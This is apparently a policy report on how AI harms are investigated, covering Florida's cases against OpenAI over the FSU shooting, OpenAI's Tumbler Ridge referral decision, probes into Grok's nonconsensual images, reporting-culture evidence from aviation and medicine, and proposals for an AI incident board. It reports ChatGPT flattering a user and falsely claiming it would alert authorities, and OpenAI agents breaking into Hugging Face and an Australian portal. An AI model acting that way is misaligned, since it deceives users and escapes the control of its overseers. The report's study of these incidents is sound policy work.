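On 1 June Uthmeier's office also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and collecting children's data, and devotes only a few paragraphs to the shooting. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*), none of which requires the state to prove that anyone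 at OpenAI intended anyone to die.

### One office, two cases

The Kordel ruling allows parallel civil and criminal cases but leaves a defendant room to object if the government conceals the criminal one. Uthmeier's office made the criminal investigation public before the civil suit and mentioned it again when announcing the suit in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, so OpenAI cannot easily object that the investigation was concealed.

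OpenAI can ask the judge to pause the civil case until the criminal one ends. Its employees are protected against self-incrimination, but the company is not, so documents it hands over in the civil suit could help prosecutors. Neither announcement mentions separate teams for the two cases.

Most of the complaint's quotations from Ikner's chats come from a lawsuit by a victim's widow, although the office's own prosecutors had read the chats. Whatever the reason, using this public source makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the office's criminal team passed evidence to its civil team.

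A larger group of states began its own inquiry that month. On 12 June New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about advertising, user engagement, health data, children, older people and internal policies, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The Next Web (2026) put the group at 42 states, while ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* said only "several". OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). This subpoena may reveal more than Florida's criminal one about why ChatGPT behaves as it does, because it covers deep-learning models and how the company keeps users engaged.

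OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the court found that it lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The motion cites the attack on Hugging Face and other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Those incidents support the general claim that OpenAI releases unsafe products, but they reveal little about why ChatGPT answered Ikner as it did. The court appears not to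 have ruled on the motion by early December.

Uthmeier's investigation was still under way on 8 September, when he said he would seek new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes, as Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*. His plan suggests some doubt that existing law covers these companies, though he was also campaigning for election in November. No criminal charge against OpenAI appears to have followed.

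### What Ikner's conversations can show

The Orlando television station WKMG obtained thousands of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT from about a year through a public records request to the local prosecutor. According to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), he discussed loneliness, religion, exercise and video games, and asked repeatedly about terrorism. In April 2025 he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims it usually took to attract media coverage. ChatGPT replied that three or more would almost certainly bring national coverage. He then asked about guns and about when the student union was busiest.

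OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage a crime. Many of the answers are defensible on their own, since plenty of students want to know when a building is crowded. The case against OpenAI depends on the order of the questions, because someone who asks this just after asking about a shooting on campus should get a different answer.

The two public accounts appear to disagree about the order of Ikner's questions. According to WKMG, he asked how the country would react to a shooting before he asked about guns and the student union. According to the state's complaint, he asked what would happen after a mass shooting only after those conversations. He may have raised the subject more than once. A jury would need the complete timestamped log to determine what Ikner had told ChatGPT before each answer.

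Short quotations can mislead in other ways too. The complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Ikner that Friday evenings were notably busy at the student union, but the attack was on a Thursday. The rest of the answer may have covered other days.

Investigators cannot tell from even a perfect log whether Ikner would have attacked without ChatGPT. After the Tempe crash, police could calculate whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time, because stopping distance can be worked out from a car's speed and brakes, but nobody can make a similar calculation about a person's decision to shoot people. Investigators could look for evidence that Ikner had got the same information elsewhere or had settled on a plan before asking ChatGPT. Such evidence would make it more likely that he would have attacked anyway, but would not prove it.

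More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in the murder case, where they can help show that Ikner planned the attack. Lawyers in a case against OpenAI would use the same messages to show that ChatGPT helped him. Both can be true, but strong evidence of his planning also supports OpenAI's defence. In October the company asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the shooting, arguing that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a "product", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

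Investigators can at least test the chatbot's side of the conversation. But they would need the version of the model that Ikner used, and by April 2026 OpenAI had released several newer ones. They would also need his account's history, because ChatGPT's memory feature adapts answers to what a user has said before, and a new account might get a different answer to the same question.

### Tumbler Ridge

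In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT months earlier. Michigan Public, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the posts and that staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided against it.

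OpenAI banned the account, but later told Canadian authorities that the attacker had opened another without being detected. OpenAI has said that its rules at the time required a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others before it contacted the police, and that the activity it saw fell short of this. After the attack, it said it was strengthening its rules for referring accounts to the police.

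This failure differs from the one Florida alleges because a better-behaved chatbot would not have prevented it. OpenAI's monitoring found the Tumbler Ridge account, and the staff who read the posts understood that they were worrying. But the company decided not to call the police and later failed to recognise the same person on a new account.

A lower threshold for referring accounts to the police has drawbacks, even if it looks obviously right in hindsight. Suppose a company's reviewers flag 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and ten belong to people who are planning an attack. If the company refers every account, the police receive 999 false alarms for each real threat. Some of those users will be novelists, and others will be people in distress who may stop confiding in anyone after a police visit. If reviewers can narrow the 10,000 accounts to 100 without losing any of the ten,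 the police receive only nine false alarms for each real threat. To choose a threshold sensibly, somebody outside the company would have to see how well its reviewers can tell these groups apart.

Canadian institutions would each approach the account with different questions:

- Police want to know how the attacker prepared and whether anyone else took part.
- A British Columbia coroner establishes how people died and can recommend changes, but may not decide who is legally responsible.
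- A privacy commissioner can examine whether a company was entitled to read, keep or disclose a user's messages.
- Ministers can ask whether the law should require companies to report threats.

These questions can put conflicting pressures on a company. Police may wish that OpenAI had disclosed more, while a privacy commissioner may worry about how many private conversations its staff read. Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to. OpenAI could therefore probably have told the police lawfully if it had judged the danger immediate.

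None of these questions quite covers whether the decision to stay silent was reasonable given what staff had seen. A civil court may have to decide that, because the family of a badly wounded victim is suing OpenAI. The family's lawyers can request the internal messages in which staff discussed the account, though a settlement could keep those messages private.

### Grok

By early January 2026, people were using Grok, an AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Grok is built into Musk's social network X and also available separately. Four authorities were investigating by 3 February, according to GRC Report's *French & UK Watchdogs Launch Parallel Probes Into Grok*.

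| Authority | Law | Main question | Steps by early February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Did X extract data unlawfully, and was it complicit in the possession of child sexual abuse material? | Searched X's Paris office; summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to hearings in April |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Did X do enough to stop the images from spreading and remove them quickly? | Used its formal powers to demand information |
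| The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator | Data protection law | Did the companies use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards? | Sent urgent questions on 7 January; opened formal investigations by 3 February |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | Opened an investigation in late January |

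X responded differently to the prosecutor and to Ofcom. Musk called the search of X's Paris office a "political attack", while X told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to deal with the problem. This may be because a fix can satisfy much of what a regulator wants, whereas a prosecutor is investigating images that already exist. The prosecutor had also summoned Musk personally.

Ofcom said it was working closely with the ICO and with authorities abroad, including the Commission, but did not say what evidence they exchange. French criminal investigations are secret by law, so documents from the Paris search would not automatically reach the regulators, but the regulators can demand many of the same records themselves.

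Running several investigations has an advantage because each law has gaps. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph, has Grok undress her, and posts the result on X. Ofcom can ask why X did not stop the picture from spreading. If he makes the same picture in the separate Grok service and keeps it to himself, Ofcom has no power to investigate how Grok created it, because the Online Safety Act excludes some content from one-to-one chatbot conversations that users do not share. The ICO can still act, because the photograph is the woman's personal data. Ofcom said only the government and Parliament could extend its powers.

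The cause is also easier to establish than in the Florida case. The user chose the victim and typed the request, but Grok produced the harmful picture, so investigators do not have to guess what the user would have done next. They can give the same request to the same version of Grok and see whether it refuses. If it complies, they can ask whether xAI had tested for such requests and why any filter failed.

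The ICO planned to do some of this work by analysing Grok's technical design and safeguards. Of the inquiries into these three cases, this one comes closest to a search for causes, although the ICO is also deciding whether to impose a fine, which could be up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both British regulators expected their inquiries to take months and had reached no conclusions by February.

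### Conversation logs as evidence

| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge | Grok, by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and system records | The local prosecutor had the chats and released thousands to journalists | OpenAI held the chats and its own alerts; it told Canadian authorities about both accounts | Ofcom and the ICO asked the companies for information; French investigators searched an office |
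| Changes to the product or rules | OpenAI said it works on its safeguards continuously | OpenAI promised stronger rules on contacting the police | X reported new measures within about four weeks of the ICO's first questions |
| Public account of the causes | Allegations in lawsuits | Newspaper reporting on OpenAI's decision | None from the regulators |

X made its change early in the investigations, so it did not need their findings. Publicity, the threat of fines or the fact that the fault was fairly obvious could alone have been enough to prompt the change. It is harder to know what OpenAI should change after the Florida shooting, because its chatbot's answers were mostly ordinary facts.

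A conversation log records only what the user and the chatbot wrote, so investigators need separate records to learn whether an automatic filter raised an alert, whether an employee read it, and what the employee's manager decided. Prosecutors in Florida had the chats before they demanded OpenAI's policies. A newspaper revealed the most important evidence about Tumbler Ridge, that OpenAI staff had considered calling the police.

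The chatbot's statements are also weak evidence of company practice. According to Florida's complaint, ChatGPT told one suicidal user that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, but it did not. An investigator who read only the log might think OpenAI had such a procedure, when the model may have invented it.

A long chat log usually contains something that helps each side. A family suing Google over a Florida man's suicide says the company's Gemini chatbot urged him to stage an attack near Miami's airport. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both claims could be true of the same conversations.

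Counting how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way across a whole conversation helps to guard against selective quotation. ChatGPT had persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed their complete chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to figures in Florida's complaint. Those figures are evidence of a pattern in the model that a developer could measure and try to correct. Researchers would need conversations from many users, including those who came to no harm, to learn how common the pattern is.

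That would require reading the private messages of people who have done nothing wrong. Even a single case can involve a serious loss of privacy. The records that Florida released include Ikner's questions about depression and suicide, as well as those about the shooting. They had no special protection of the kind given to cockpit recordings, and WKMG needed only a public records request to get them. Nobody has measured whether such releases make other people less willing to tell a chatbot that they are thinking of hurting someone. If they do, companies will miss warnings they could have acted on.

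## Whether punishment reduces reporting: counts, surveys and interviews

Judges, companies and safety investigators have argued that people stop talking when they fear punishment. Much of the evidence comes from aviation. Denmark promised immunity to staff who reported their mistakes, while Dutch prosecutors, at about the same time, took three air traffic controllers to court.

### Denmark's immunity law

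In August 2001 Denmark began requiring pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety incidents, and in return gave them confidentiality and immunity. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by GAIN, an international aviation safety group. The guide drew on an account by Peter Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation. Dekker and Laursen also cite Nørbjerg for their claim that confidential systems "all show a huge increase" in reporting, so their claim is not independent evidence.

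Most of that jump probably came from a change in what controllers had to report. The regulator issued a new list that included equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Reports of the most serious type, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The 15 earlier reports therefore all seem to have been of this type, and reporting of comparable incidents roughly tripled.

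Pilots had filed reports before the law, so their figures allow a fairer comparison. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, says pilots' reports rose by more than 75%. It counts 3,617 reports in total for 2002. About 24% of them (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control, which is consistent with Naviair's figure.

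Immunity was only one of several changes. Staff now faced a fine for not reporting. Naviair wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms and set up a department with six investigators, who told the people who filed reports what they had found. The law also gave people a reason to report mistakes that somebody else might report. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps her immunity only if she reports it too, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The counts can't separate the effects of these changes, though a fine alone would have been hard to enforce for mistakes that nobody else had noticed.

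Staff get immunity only if they report within 72 hours, and it does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Naviair can still retrain a controller or remove her from duty if her report shows that she is no longer competent. The Danish figures therefore show that people will admit to near misses under these terms, but not whether they would admit to a mistake that killed someone.

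### The Dutch controllers

On 10 December 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three controllers. The trial court fined two and acquitted one, and in November 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

Moxon reported in the aviation press that controllers then filed 50% fewer reports, and quoted the head of LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, as saying it was "still suffering". The *Safety Evolution Guide*, an account of LVNL's methods by the industry association CANSO, gives the yearly numbers of reported incidents that air traffic control had caused.

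| Year | Reports | What happened in the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecution of the three controllers |
| 2001 | 36 | |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court finds all three guilty in November |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

Reports fell 42% from 2000 to 2002. Most of the fall came before the appeal court's convictions in 2002, although LVNL (2024) wrote that reports tumbled after them. The earlier prosecution and fines are a more plausible cause. Reports were back at 45 by 2004, two years before Dutch law protected people who reported, so legal protection cannot explain the recovery.

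The numbers are also small. If controllers had filed reports at a steady average rate of 36 a year, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in twenty. The table has no figures from before the 1998 incident, so it does not show what a normal year looked like.

Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, looked for the same effect elsewhere in Dutch aviation. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the aviation police before joining LVNL, and gathered 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires from pilots, controllers, police, judges and others. Two Dutch airlines had also faced judicial investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution. Both said their pilots were not filing fewer reports, but one had run a campaign to encourage reporting, which it conceded might have hidden an effect. Houtman suggested that controllers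 may have reacted more strongly because they talk to many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot works with one.

A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that the Dutch fall in reporting had not appeared across Europe, and LVNL called its experience "one of the only reported cases" among air traffic organisations. LVNL was also using the figures to persuade the government to change the law. The fall was probably real, and LVNL described controllers reporting only "comfortable" incidents and cooperating less with investigators, but the evidence comes from one organisation and one prosecution.

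### The American reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who used it. Pilots distrusted the programme because the FAA also enforced the rules, according to NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

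Anyone in aviation may send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's analysts remove identifying details and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and only if it has not found the person in violation during the previous five years. NASA warns people not to report accidents or crimes through ASRS, because it passes those reports on with the names attached.

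NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The waiver of penalties cannot be everyone's motive for reporting, because about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article by AOPA, an American pilots' association. It may matter a great deal to other reporters. NASA has told the government that removing the protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data", but this is a forecast by the organisation that runs the system.

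The change from the FAA to NASA suggests that a promise of leniency works better when the body receiving reports cannot punish. A count of reports under the FAA's programme would strengthen that case. Europe's AI Office, like the FAA, can punish those who report to it, because it can fine companies.

### Michigan's hospitals

The University of Michigan's hospitals began a different experiment in 2001. When they investigated and found that a medical error had injured a patient, they told the patient, apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. They defended care they considered reasonable. The programme was fully in place by 2003.

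Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the program began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from about 16 months to a little under a year, and the hospitals' liability costs also fell.

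These results are evidence against the common legal advice to admit nothing. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling generally in Michigan during its later years. The hospitals also employed their doctors and insured themselves, so they could apologise without asking an outside insurer. A later study of similar programmes in Massachusetts, which used comparison hospitals, found slower growth in claims or legal costs at some hospitals and no worsening at any.

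The Michigan study measured claims and costs, not how many errors staff reported or how many patients they injured. It also did not test immunity, because the hospitals paid for their mistakes. Individual doctors had less to fear when the hospital took responsibility, which may have made candour easier.

### Did punishing General Motors increase recalls?

Punishment might also encourage disclosure if it falls on those who hide a fault. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Engineers had known of problems with the switch for about a decade before GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

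In May 2014 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, fined GM $35 million, the maximum at the time, for reporting the defect late. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement.

American carmakers and importers recalled about 64 million vehicles in 2014, compared with about 22 million in 2013 and a previous record of about 31 million in 2004. GM accounted for roughly 27 million of the 2014 total. The other companies recalled about 37 million, well above the whole industry's total for 2013. Recalls stayed above 50 million in 2015 and 2016.

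The timing fits the idea that other companies were frightened, but does not prove it. Several million of the vehicles had Takata airbags that could explode and throw out metal fragments. That defect would have forced large recalls whatever happened to GM. GM had also issued more than 20 recalls in 2014 before NHTSA fined it, while Congress was holding hearings and prosecutors were investigating. Publicity and the threat of punishment may therefore have mattered more than the fine.

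Companies may also prefer to announce bad news when others are doing so. *Hiding in the Herd*, a 2022 study of American car recalls from 1966 to 2013, found that about 73% came in clusters and that the stock market punished the first company in a cluster most. The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of candour, since one fault in a popular model can add millions. A better test would compare how long each company took, before and after 2014, to report a defect after its engineers first recognised it.

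Even with these doubts, the recall figures don't suggest that penalties for concealment made companies report less. GM was penalized for what it did after learning of the fault, whereas the Dutch controllers were prosecuted for the mistake itself.

### Unwritten reports on data breaches

Legal risk may also lead a company to investigate a failure but avoid writing down what it finds, and counts of reports don't capture this. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied this effect in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Between 2020 and 2022, they held 69 interviews with people who deal with cyberattacks, including 23 lawyers as well as forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

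None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they told them not to as standard practice. This was most common among lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers. Some interviewees called these lawyers' firms "breach mills" because they handled thousands of incidents a year using the same routine.

After courts ordered several companies to hand over breach reports, the lawyers tried to keep evidence from people who might sue. Their methods also kept it from the people who had to repair the systems. They often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client's staff, and limited which employees could see the findings. Some insisted on hiring a security firm that did not know the client's network well. Lawyers also routinely refused to give written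 findings to insurers, regulators or the police.

Suppose an intruder enters through an outdated server. The investigator explains this to the company's lawyer by telephone, and the engineers replace the server. Without a written report, the engineers may not learn that the intruder, once inside, moved freely because the network had no internal barriers. One investigator described dealing with a company lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

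Schwarcz and colleagues had at least two team members at each interview and later sent their conclusions to the participants for correction. They did not record the interviews, because early participants were uncomfortable with that, and they did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. They acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or its exact causes. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also reports 69 expert interviews and shares three authors with the privilege study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

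The study mainly concerns civil lawsuits, not prison or fines. It also can't show whether Joseph Sullivan's conviction made security chiefs more guarded, because nearly all the interviews must have taken place before the jury's verdict in October 2022. But it describes what lawyers tell investigators to do, whereas in most surveys people predict their own behaviour.

### What staff say about fear

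Houtman's interviewees gave several reasons for not reporting, including shame, inconvenient procedures and fear of punishment, especially by the courts. They seldom named punishment by the courts first. Pilots and controllers also said that they reported events that recorders would reveal anyway, so incidents without an automatic record are the most likely to go unreported.

Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). The barrier both groups named most often was hearing nothing back after reporting, cited by about 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. *Drawing the Line*, Hudson's report for the Dutch parliament, describes a similar problem at a petrochemical company. Its workers mostly reported near misses with mechanical causes, perhaps because they thought managers would fix a valve but not a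 conflict between production targets and safety.

Organisations put more weight on the law than individuals do. A task force at Eurocontrol (2022), which coordinates European air traffic, named fear of prosecution and lack of confidentiality as the two main legal barriers to reporting. Some governments told the European Commission that reporting in their countries was low because people feared prosecution or blame from superiors. These bodies may see a pattern that individuals miss, but many represent people who would benefit from protection.

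Surveys may also understate fear of punishment, because a nurse may find it easier to say that the reporting form takes too long than to admit she was afraid. Someone who has hidden a serious mistake may not answer at all.

Few experiments have tested whether punishment reduces reporting. In *Error Management in Audit Firms*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2014) gave auditors hypothetical cases and varied how the firm treated mistakes. Auditors were more willing to report an error when the firm treated it as something to learn from than when it punished people. Random assignment makes it more likely that the firm's attitude caused the difference, but the auditors risked nothing by their answers. No experiment appears to have randomly given some professionals immunity from real penalties and then counted the mistakes they reported. Such a trial would be hard to run fairly, though a regulator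 could introduce a protection in one region before another.

### Who decides what counts as an honest mistake

Most aviation bodies favour a just culture rather than immunity for everything. This means punishing recklessness and intentional wrongdoing, but not honest mistakes that people report. In a foreword to the GAIN guide, the psychologist James Reason wrote that organisations trying this approach judged only around 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable. If so, most people could report safely, but they would have to know in advance that their own actions would not be judged culpable.

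Protection from punishment is hard to promise because the rules use vague terms. New Zealand's aviation authority said in 2004 that it tried to act only against recklessness, but the law made carelessness an offence. The authority thought this was why many people hesitated to report. Alaska Airlines protected simple mistakes but not a "series of errors", which it defined as more than one, and left managers to interpret each case.

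In Denmark, Naviair's investigators decide first, because they tell management who filed a report only if it reveals incompetence, gross negligence or substance abuse. Prosecutors have a larger role in the Dutch system. They meet the aviation industry four times a year to discuss real cases and agree on what counts as gross negligence. They need a judge's permission to obtain material from a safety investigation that a company carried out after a compulsory report. They may use the report as evidence against others, but not against the person who filed it.

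A Dutch court can still order a prosecution if an injured person complains that prosecutors refused to bring one. This protects victims from a private understanding between prosecutors and the industry, but it also means prosecutors cannot guarantee staff that they will not be prosecuted. LVNL reported in 2024 that there had been no prosecutions in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years. It took this as a sign of trust, but the absence of prosecutions does not show how many cases prosecutors had considered.

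Hudson proposed a joint body, with equal numbers from aviation and the prosecution service, to list unacceptable behaviour in advance. This would reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was predictable once it has happened. Investigators can also ask whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If the Dutch prosecutors had asked this about the Schiphol controllers, they would have had to consider working conditions in the tower, which the court said were not optimal.

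A panel judging an engineer at an AI company would find it hard to say what a competent colleague would have done. Pilots and controllers have licences, standard procedures and decades of past cases, while an engineer who lets a risky test continue may be following a practice that her company introduced last month.

### More reports do not necessarily mean more safety

A rise in reports can mean that people have become more honest or that more is going wrong. In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. The units where nurses rated their managers more highly recorded more errors, probably because the nurses were more willing to discuss them.

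A fall in reports is also ambiguous. When reports to an American safety programme for charter and business flights declined in 2025, its organisers suggested that flying might have become safer or that staff might have stopped taking part, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens.

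Researchers can't tell from reports alone whether incidents have become more common or people have become more willing to report them. They also need a count of incidents that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose radar shows that aircraft came too close 60 times in one year, and controllers reported 15 of those cases. The next year radar shows 50 cases, and controllers report 45. Reports have tripled even though there were fewer cases. The published Danish and Dutch figures include no such independent count. AI developers could make one by searching a random sample of transcripts for failures and checking how many their staff had reported.

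Reports also improve safety only when somebody acts on them. The Danish Society for Patient Safety complained in *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* that Danish health care put too much effort into reporting and too little into making improvements. According to CANSO's guide, LVNL analyses about 2,000 reports a year and typically makes 10 to 15 recommendations from them. Denmark's aviation authority found many cases in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and both the authority and the air traffic services took action. These responses plausibly improved safety, but nobody can count how many collisions they prevented. After 50 years of collecting reports, NASA calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable".

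## Proposals for an AI incident investigation body

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2024 that the United States create an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures, much as investigation boards do in transport. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and anyone else could report others voluntarily. CSET wanted a reporting system in place while the stakes were still relatively low.

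The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted several more proposals within months. Some would create a new public body, while others would rely on a regulator or on outside researchers whom the companies invite.

### Who would investigate, and with what access

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed a system for only the gravest threats. Before releasing an advanced AI system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. If an event weakened any claim in the case, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega took these elements from American rules on nuclear power, aviation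 and research on dangerous organisms.

METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would not require a new agency.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that could compel documents and testimony, Common Dreams reported. In September 2026, Democratic Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a narrower bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). In November, members of both parties backed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board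 (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

| | Ortega | METR | Arnold and Llerena | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A government agency | Independent researchers, alone or checking the company's work | A federal body working with outside experts | A federal board with engineers and forensic staff |
| Trigger | An event that weakens the developer's national security case | The most serious incidents in a company's log | "Clear triggers" for Congress to define | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure; near misses |
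| How it gets evidence | A legal right to information and access to the system | The company's consent | Power to compel documents and testimony | Subpoenas |
| Result | Security changes that developers must make | An account of the causes and a check on the planned fix | Expert findings, with legal protection for some confidential information | Reviews that do not assign legal fault |

METR's plan is the most detailed about what investigators should find out. They would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training, for example by checking whether a round of training had rewarded similar behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix dealt with that cause, which the developer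 usually decides alone at present.

In the most thorough inquiries, METR would like researchers to retrain a model without some of its training data and see how its behaviour changes. Retraining the largest models is expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller ones, which may not behave the same way.

Ortega's agency could test a system extensively from the outside and examine some of its internal workings. Ortega cautioned in 2025 that no technique could reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, so access to those workings would mainly speed up the outside tests.

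A company that expects embarrassing findings can decline to invite outside investigators, or set the terms as OpenAI did for METR. A subpoena would remove that choice, but investigators would still need people and computers to run the model. Arnold and Llerena therefore ask for staff and resources as well as legal powers.

### Which failures would qualify

The best-known case, which involved Hugging Face, might not qualify for review under Markey's bill. The board would mainly review attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is a private company. The bill's supporters could argue that the government already counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, but OpenAI could dispute whether that covers every software platform.

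A breach in Australia would be even harder to include because the portal involved belonged to a foreign government, although most of the evidence was presumably in the United States. OpenAI's agents broke into the statistics portal, which was used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Johnson reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox.

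Markey's board could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and unauthorised attacks that were "narrowly averted". These clauses would give it some room to investigate an attack that did not hit a federal system.

Ortega's definition covers near misses automatically. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur break into computers, and a researcher then watches an amateur use the model to do so in a harmless test. The developer would have to report the test because its claim was wrong. But developers write their own claims, and a vague claim is hard to disprove. Ortega's system also applies only after a model's public release, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar documents for internal use. Without that extension, the system would not cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

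The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The Act's 72-hour deadline will therefore not apply to most escapes in which nobody is hurt.

### Police, courts and money

Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting investigations to one agency, with priority over others, to avoid duplication. Congress would have to decide whether that priority applied to the FBI. If Congress copied the NTSB's rule on intentional crimes, the FBI would lead when a criminal had hijacked an AI agent, and the safety body would lead when the agent had acted without anyone's instruction.

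Investigators often can't tell these cases apart at first. When Hugging Face called law enforcement, it did not know who was running the agents. The lead role would therefore have to be easy to transfer in both directions, which the NTSB's rule does not ensure.

Markey's board would work separately from enforcement, "without assigning legal fault or liability". That wording limits what the board may conclude, but does not by itself prevent a lawyer from quoting its report at a trial. Congress would have to add a rule like the NTSB's to prevent that. It would also have to decide whether prosecutors could obtain the board's interviews, because an engineer who has just approved a disastrous test will want to know that before she talks to the board.

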